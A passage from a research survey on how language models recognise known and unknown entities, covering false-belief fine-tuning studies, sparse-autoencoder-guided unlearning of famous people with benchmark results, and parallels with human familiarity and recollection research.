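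Later work has examined how far the effects of such training spread and how long they last. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model extended an implanted belief to related ones but also changed unrelated beliefs. An 8-billion-parameter model preserved the unrelated beliefs better but did not always change the related ones much. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model to accept whatever facts its prompt supplies. This works better than prompting the original model, but the trained model abandons these beliefs more easily under repeated push-back than a model trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* replicates some of the original results and argues that models have collections of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that one test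 can check.

### A direct test of recognition

No study appears to have tested whether a known-entity feature becomes active on a newly taught name. The KEEN score rose when Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 on paragraphs about particular entities, but those were real entities with Wikipedia pages, so many of them had probably appeared in the model's pretraining data.

The closest work on features is *MoRFI* (2026). It fine-tunes models on question-and-answer sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, labeled with the method of Gekhman and colleagues. It then applies existing sparse autoencoders to the fine-tuned models, finds features that change steadily as the unknown share rises, and steers with them to see which most affect the answers. This identifies traces of learning new facts in general, but the paper does not test how the model responds to the name of a newly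 taught person.

A direct test could use Gemma 2 2B because, as Che and Li note, its two entity features and the labeled entities are already public.

1. Invent several hundred people by combining common first, middle and last names, as in the biography experiment, and confirm that the model cannot answer questions about them.
2. Divide them at random into four groups. Train the model on question-and-answer pairs about the first group and on varied documents about the second. For the third, use text that repeats the names without describing the people, such as lists of attendees. Leave the fourth out. Names in the first three groups should appear equally often.
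3. Check with new questions which attributes the model has learned.
4. Read both features at the last token of each name, and compare how often they are active with their rates on entities that the model has known since pretraining.

The existing dictionary might fit the fine-tuned model badly. Recomputing the separation score on entities that were not part of the training would test this. A probe trained before the fine-tuning would give a second measurement independent of the dictionary.

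The third and fourth groups matter most for interpreting the result.

| Where the known-entity feature becomes active | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three groups of trained names | Repetition is enough for recognition |
| Only the names taught with facts | The feature depends on stored attributes |
| None of the new names, though the model answers correctly | Late facts reach the answer without the usual recognition signal |
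| All four groups, including the names left out | Training has made strangers look familiar |

The last outcome could explain the errors that Gekhman and colleagues found. If learning unknown facts raises the recognition signal for every name, the model would be more likely to guess about names it has never seen. The third outcome could make a chat model decline questions it can answer, if its refusals depend on the same signal.

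### Making a known person look unknown

Unlearning attempts the reverse, removing what a model knows about someone. Ideally, the result would match a model that was never trained on text about the person, but retraining a large model without that text is far too expensive. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, instead train the model until its vector at the person's name resembles its vectors at the names of people who do not exist.

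They first calculate Ferrando and colleagues' separation score for well-known and fictitious people. In each layer, they keep every feature that scores above 0.4 in either direction. This gives a set K of features that favor known people and a set U of features that favor unknown ones. The loss at layer ℓ is

L(ℓ) = Σ max(zⱼ + c, 0) over features j in K + Σ max(c − zⱼ, 0) over features j in U

Here zⱼ is the raw score of feature j at the last token of the person's name when the input is the name alone, and c is set to 1. Suppose K contains two features with scores of 6 and −3, and U contains two with scores of −2 and 4. The four terms are 7, 0, 3 and 0, so the loss is 10. Training changes the model's weights until every score in K is −1 or lower and every score in U is 1 or higher, which makes the loss zero.

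Gradient ascent, an older method, trains the model to make text about the person to be forgotten less likely. It has no built-in stopping point and can destroy the model's fluency if it runs too long. Yamashita and colleagues found that applying their own loss to all layers at once was unstable, so they train one randomly chosen layer at a time.

The researchers tested the method on 100 famous people from the RWKU benchmark, with the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The benchmark includes fill-in-the-blank sentences, ordinary questions and adversarial prompts, which use role-play, other languages or similar tricks to try to extract the information. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right text. For every method, the researchers kept the last saved model before accuracy on facts about other people and things fell by more than 10%.

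The table compares the paper's method with representation misdirection (RMU), applied at the same token. RMU pushes the activations in a random direction and does not use the model's recognition of entities.

| Model | Training | Blanks | Questions | Adversarial prompts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 80.7% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 56.9% | 49.4% | 64.5% | 83.8% |
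| Llama 3.1 8B | recognition features | 46.2% | 37.9% | 56.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 84.6% | 77.4% | 78.2% | 83.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | 78.2% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | recognition features | 60.4% | 48.2% | 62.6% | 82.2% |

The models kept nearly all of their other knowledge. Accuracy on a general test of academic subjects fell from 65.9% to 65.1% in Llama and from 72.8% to 70.9% in Gemma, and scores on general trivia fell by about 3 points in both.

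Training on the recognition features removed more knowledge of the target than any other method. In Llama, though, the random push produced about 70% of that reduction, averaged over the three kinds of prompt. Much of the forgetting in Llama may therefore come from disturbing the vector at the name, whatever the direction. The random push did little in Gemma, which is better evidence that the recognition features matter there.

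These scores count only correct answers, so a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that makes up a biography, even though the difference matters to the person concerned. In Gemma 2 2B, strong steering with the unknown-entity feature made the chat model decline, but the forgetting scores cannot show whether this training had the same effect.

### Whether the facts are gone

Results on adversarial prompts suggest that many of the facts remain. Before the training, Llama answered 80.3% of ordinary questions and 82.4% of adversarial prompts correctly. Afterwards, it answered 37.9% and 56.3% correctly. In Gemma, the gap grew from less than 1 point to more than 14. Such gaps should not have opened if the facts had been erased, so the training seems to have blocked the usual route from the name to the facts more effectively than it removed them.

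Even after complete erasure, a model would still guess some answers correctly. Knowing how low its scores should fall requires a comparison with a model that was never trained on text about these people.

Yamashita and colleagues also checked whether facts remained inside the model by measuring the attributes rate at the name, using words from passages about each person. Gradient ascent stopped the model from giving the answers but left the rate almost unchanged, so the vector at the name still encoded related words. Training on the recognition features greatly reduced the rate in the middle and later layers.

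The internal measurements are the strongest evidence for real forgetting, but they come from different versions of the models than the accuracies in the table. For the internal measurements, training continued until the model answered none of the questions about the person, or for the full 200 epochs. For the accuracies, training stopped much earlier to protect other knowledge. The two results therefore do not show that a single model lost its internal record of a person while keeping its other knowledge.

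The attributes rate also counts only the top 50 words, so new features could push the old words out of the top 50 without removing them from the vector. A second internal check found that the unlearned names activate the unknown-entity features and not the known-entity ones. This mostly confirms that the training reached its goal, since the loss optimizes for exactly that.

The training also acts only on the person's name. Yamashita and colleagues illustrate the method with Stephen King. A question that begins with his name would pass through the altered vector, but a question that asks who wrote *The Shining* does not contain his name, which is the answer. Questions of the second kind would show whether the model still connects King with the book.

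Relearning would be another test, which Yamashita and colleagues did not run. After unlearning, researchers could fine-tune the model on a few facts about King and ask about others left out of that training. If the omitted facts returned quickly, the model must have kept them, and unlearning would have changed only how it responds to his name. If they stayed lost, and took as long to learn again as facts about an invented person, erasure would be the better explanation. Repeating Gottesman and Geva's patching experiment on an unlearned name would be a quicker way to check whether the facts still reach the subject's vector.

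## Familiarity and recollection in human memory

People can also recognize someone without recalling who they are. *Recognizing* (Mandler, 1980) gives the example of a passenger who sees a man on a bus and is sure of having seen him before, but cannot say who he is. The passenger considers where he might know the man from, such as work, films or television, and eventually realizes that he is the butcher from the supermarket.

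Mandler used the example to illustrate two processes, recognition by familiarity and identification by retrieval. He acknowledged that recognition without any context is unusual in everyday life and seems to be absent in the laboratory, because the two processes normally work together.

### Familiarity, recollection and the rival view

In a typical recognition experiment, participants study a list of words, later see those words mixed with new ones, and say which are old. According to dual-process theory, they can recognize a word through familiarity or recollection. Familiarity is a quick sense of having met the item before, and it varies in strength. Recollection is slower and retrieves a detail of the original event, such as the fact that the word came first on the list. *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, 2002) reviews 30 years of research on the theory.

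Much of the evidence for distinguishing familiarity from recollection comes from conditions that affect one more than the other. Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022) review this evidence in *Recognition Memory*. When participants must respond quickly, or do a second task while responding, recollection falls but familiarity changes little. Flashing a word just before its test, too briefly for participants to notice, makes them more likely to judge it familiar but generally does not affect recollection.

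Single-process theorists believe that recognition draws on only one kind of evidence, the strength of the memory. In their view, people experience strong memories as recollection and weaker ones as familiarity.

### Measuring the two processes

In the remember/know procedure, which Endel Tulving introduced in 1985, participants say whether they remember studying each word they call old, or only know that it was on the list. Know responses understate familiarity because a word can be both familiar and recollected. Yonelinas, Aly and colleagues (2010), in *Recollection and Familiarity*, correct for this with the formula

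K = F(1 − R)

where K is the share of know responses, R is the probability of recollection and F is the probability that a word seems familiar enough to call old. If participants remember 40% of the old words and know 30%, then F is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The procedure depends on participants understanding the instructions, and some say they remember a word even when they can't report any detail.

Another method uses the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), the curve whose area is the AUROC. Participants rate their confidence that each word is old. Researchers first count only the most confident "old" responses and calculate the hit rate (the share of old words called old) and the false-alarm rate (the share of new words called old). They then include less confident responses step by step, and each step adds a point to the curve.

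Yonelinas (1994), in *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory*, combines the two processes as

hit rate = R + F − R × F

The strength of familiarity is d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average familiarity of old and new words. One of his hypothetical curves has d′ = 0.42 and R = 0.33. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the cutoff for calling a word old is 1.28 standard deviations above the average new word and 0.86 above the average old word, so 19% of old words pass it on familiarity alone. Recollection raises the hit rate to 0.33 + 0.19 − 0.33 × 0.19, or 46%.

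| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, familiarity alone | Hit rate, familiarity and recollection | Hit rate, one strength with unequal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 46% | 42% |
| 30% | 46% | 64% | 65% |
| 50% | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| 70% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| 90% | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Recollection adds 27 points at the strictest cutoff but only 1 at the most lenient, so it raises the left side of the curve more than the right. Real recognition curves usually have this lopsided shape, which familiarity alone cannot produce if old and new words vary equally in strength.

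A single-process model can produce it too if old words vary more in strength than new ones, perhaps because participants learned some of them better than others. The last column shows such a model, with old words varying about 1.27 times as much as new ones. At every cutoff, its hit rates are within 4 points of the two-process model's, so ordinary recognition data can hardly distinguish the models. *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* quotes a review that makes the same point, noting that both models have two parameters and fit ROC data well.

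Tests of word pairs distinguish them better. Participants study pairs, then try to tell the original pairs from rearranged ones. Since every word is familiar, familiarity helps little, and the dual-process model predicts a nearly straight line instead of a curve. Yonelinas and colleagues report that well over 50 published experiments have found these flatter curves in tests of pairs or of where an item came from.

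The three main methods of estimating familiarity and recollection also tend to agree. Yonelinas (2001), in *Consciousness, Control, and Confidence*, compared remember/know judgments, ROC curves and a procedure in which participants must accept words from one study list and reject words from another. The estimates were almost identical under standard conditions.

### Evidence from patients and brain scans

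If familiarity and recollection are separate, brain damage should be able to impair either one without the other. Researchers have looked for this in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the adjacent perirhinal cortex. *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe* (Yonelinas, 2025) describes patients who had survived cardiac arrest, which was expected to damage mainly the hippocampus. Their recollection was poor but their familiarity was not. The researchers could not confirm the extent of the damage because the patients' pacemakers ruled out brain scans. Another patient, known as NB, had poor familiarity but not poor recollection. To treat NB's epilepsy, surgeons had removed part of the left perirhinal cortex but spared the hippocampus.

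Wixted and Squire (2010), in *The role of the human hippocampus in familiarity-based and recollection-based recognition memory*, accept that familiarity and recollection are distinct processes but deny that they depend on different parts of the medial temporal lobe. Recalling a list without cues requires recollection, while recognizing its words can also draw on familiarity. If the hippocampus supported only recollection, damage to it should impair recall more than recognition. In one group of patients with hippocampal damage, scores were 1.83 standard deviations below normal on recall and 1.91 below on recognition.

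Yonelinas and others had reported better recognition than recall in 56 patients whose brains had lacked oxygen, but Wixted and Squire trace this result to one unusual person among the 55 controls. Without that person, the patients' deficits were 0.59 for recognition and 0.68 for recall, a difference that was not significant. A different patient group consistently shows both deficits, but *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* counters that researchers had selected those patients for extremely low scores on tests of both recall and recognition, which could explain why both were impaired.

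Brain scans are hard to interpret for the same reason. In many studies, hippocampal activity during learning predicts whether people will later recall details, and perirhinal activity predicts familiarity. Wixted and Squire object that people are also more confident about items whose details they recall, so these studies compare strong memories with weak ones. When researchers control for strength, the hippocampus also shows a familiarity signal.

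Argyropoulos, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory*, tested another patient, MH, who had damage to the right perirhinal cortex. Like NB, MH had impaired familiarity and preserved recollection. But patients with hippocampal damage also had impaired familiarity compared with healthy people. Across the patients, hippocampal volume uniquely predicted recollection scores, while the volume of the parahippocampal cortex, another neighboring area, uniquely predicted familiarity scores. These results support the theory's claim that the two processes depend on different regions, but not its emphasis on the perirhinal cortex.

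The dispute is still open. *Clinical recognition memory testing in older adults should move beyond accuracy alone* (2026) describes dual-process theory as the more widely held view, and Yonelinas now writes that the processes do not map one-to-one onto single brain regions. However, *Revisiting the remember–know task* reports a failure to replicate an influential 1990 remember/know result that had seemed to rule out single-process explanations. It also notes that other researchers have reconciled much of the remaining behavioral evidence with a single process. *Context familiarity is a third kind of episodic memory* (2024) proposes adding a third process, familiarity with the setting in which an item appeared.

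### The feeling of knowing

People can also judge whether they know an answer that they cannot recall. Hart studied this feeling of knowing in 1965 with a design that Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe. A participant tries to recall an answer, judges whether it is in memory, and then tries to pick it from several options.

Schacter (1983) writes that in a number of experiments, feeling-of-knowing judgments predicted better than chance which forgotten answers people would recognize. Nelson and colleagues found that the judgments also predicted how well people relearned the answers. People with a stronger feeling of knowing searched their memory for longer before giving up. This relationship was substantial when people gave no answer, but absent or reversed when they guessed wrong.

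The feeling of knowing concerns a particular answer, and its nearest equivalent in Gemma models is the uncertainty feature. The passenger's feeling on the bus concerns a person, and its nearest equivalent is the unknown-entity feature.

### Where the model findings resemble human memory

In Bielik 11B, the familiarity score rose with an entity's popularity, much as repeated study makes an item more familiar to a person. The average scores don't show whether the model's familiarity is all-or-none or a matter of degree. Psychologists face a similar question about recollection and familiarity in people, and the shape of the ROC curve could help answer it for language models too.

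Researchers could test whether recognition in a language model is all-or-none or graded by plotting an ROC curve for real names of similar popularity against invented ones, using the familiarity score as the confidence rating. If recognition were all-or-none, the real names the model did not recognize would score like invented ones, and the curve would be nearly straight after an initial jump. A graded signal would give a smooth curve. The score would need to come from a probe rather than from Gemma Scope features, which set weak activations to zero and would therefore produce a straight segment even if the signal were graded.

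The AUROC alone cannot show whether recognition involves recollection or only familiarity. Yonelinas's hypothetical curve with d′ = 0.42 and 33% recollection has an area of about 0.74. Familiarity without recollection gives the same area if d′ is 0.92.

Mandler attributed familiarity to the integration of an item's own parts, and retrieval to the item's relations with other things. His account of familiarity also has a parallel in language models. In Gemma 2, early attention heads merge the parts of a name, and the unknown-entity feature can respond to an unfamiliar combination of ordinary words, such as "20 Angry Men".

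Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell describe a computational model of the brain in which a new item weakly activates many units in the cortex, while a studied item strongly activates a few. Brzezinka tested nearly the same idea with measures of how concentrated activity is, but the scores do not show which group of names had the more concentrated activity.

Models can also recognize a name without having reliable facts about the person, as the smallest Bielik model did with famous athletes. That model often identified the athlete correctly, though, whereas the passenger who sees the butcher on the bus cannot say who he is. A closer match would be a name that scores high on familiarity but for which the model cannot give an occupation.

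Wixted and Squire's objection about strength also applies to models. The names a model recognizes best tend to be those it knows most about, so a supposed recognition signal may only reflect the number of stored facts. Researchers could control for this by selecting entities about which a model answers every question wrongly and checking whether the familiarity score still rises with the number of mentions in training. If it did, recognition would not depend on usable facts.

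Confident errors after recognition are harder to compare between people and models. Briefly flashing a word makes it more familiar to a person without supplying any detail about when they studied it. Steering Gemma 4 12B toward familiarity had a loosely similar effect, leading the model to write biographies of people it didn't know. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have made such an error without steering when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. But a participant who mistakes a new word for an old one only says yes to it, whereas the model goes on to invent facts.

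Hart's design would work on a language model almost unchanged. Researchers could ask the model a question and, if it failed, have it judge whether it could pick the answer from four options, then show the options. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored many facts that they could not directly recall, so there should be stored facts for the judgments to detect. Gemma 2 2B's judgments might be poor, since it tended to answer "Yes" even when asked whether it knew entities that it did not know.

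### Where the comparison fails

Psychologists use "recognition" more narrowly than researchers who study entities in language models. Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell distinguish knowing that an animal is a dog from recognizing a particular dog from an earlier encounter, and they count only the second as familiarity. A participant in a list experiment already knows nearly all of the words, old and new, and must judge which ones appeared in that session. A language model that responds differently to Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin is instead distinguishing a name it has learned from one it has not.

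Pretraining also leaves a model with no record of when or where it read a name, although each batch of text changes its weights a little. A model could therefore answer "know" in Tulving's procedure but would have no learning episode to report as "remember". Its recall of the sport Jordan plays is closer to a person's general knowledge than to recollection. Mandler's butcher is a better comparison than the list experiments, because identifying the man means retrieving general facts about him.

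Some of the best evidence for two processes in people comes from timing, but that evidence does not carry over to models. A model recognizes a name and retrieves facts about it in a single pass through the network, and every layer runs whatever the name is. Depth in the network is only a rough substitute for time. In Gemma 2 2B, the two entity features come a few layers before the main heads that extract attributes, which looks like familiarity followed by retrieval. But earlier layers already add attributes to the vector at the name, so the facts may be in that vector before the features are active.

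A single pass also has no equivalent of the passenger's search for a context. Mandler describes a related theory in which people call an item old if its familiarity is above a high cutoff and new if it is below a low one, and search their memory only when it falls in between. Brzezinka's simulated gate works somewhat like this, except that other software would start the search.

Deleting parts of a network is also weaker evidence for separate processes than damage to a brain. A head at layer 18 cannot affect a signal at layer 15, so deleting the head will impair retrieval and spare recognition at the name because of the order of the layers. It would be more informative to remove the familiarity signal at the name and find that the model still recalls facts about people it knows.

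### Recognition tests on language models

Some researchers have given language models recognition tests based on those used with people. *Memory GAPS (2024)* gives Mistral 7B a list of 48 simple English words in its prompt, followed by 32 cue words in each test. In the recognition test, the model says whether the cue is on the list. In the recall test, it names a word from the list that the cue evokes, or answers "none".

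*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models (2025)* asks models to memorize a set of facts and then tell them from foils made by rearranging the same material. It measures the evidence that a test item q is old as

a(q) = log[P(old | q) / P(new | q)]

where the probabilities come from the model. Positive values favor "old", so a(q) resembles a graded memory strength with a cutoff at zero. Because the foils reuse studied material, a person would need recollection to reject them, much as in tests of word pairs.

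In both designs, the studied material stays in the prompt, where the model's attention heads can read it during the test. This is like letting a person look at the study list during a memory test.

*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models (2023)* avoids this by training the model on the study sentences. A trial counts as correct if the model's loss is lower on a studied sentence than on a new one. The experiment treats low loss as a proxy for familiarity, but low loss could also mean that the model can reproduce the sentence word for word, which is closer to recall. A choice between two items also gives a single accuracy score, not the ROC curve that psychologists use to separate familiarity from recollection.

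These experiments give the model something like a learning episode, but they test recently studied words and sentences rather than names learned in pretraining. For entities, the comparison with human recognition is therefore still only an analogy.
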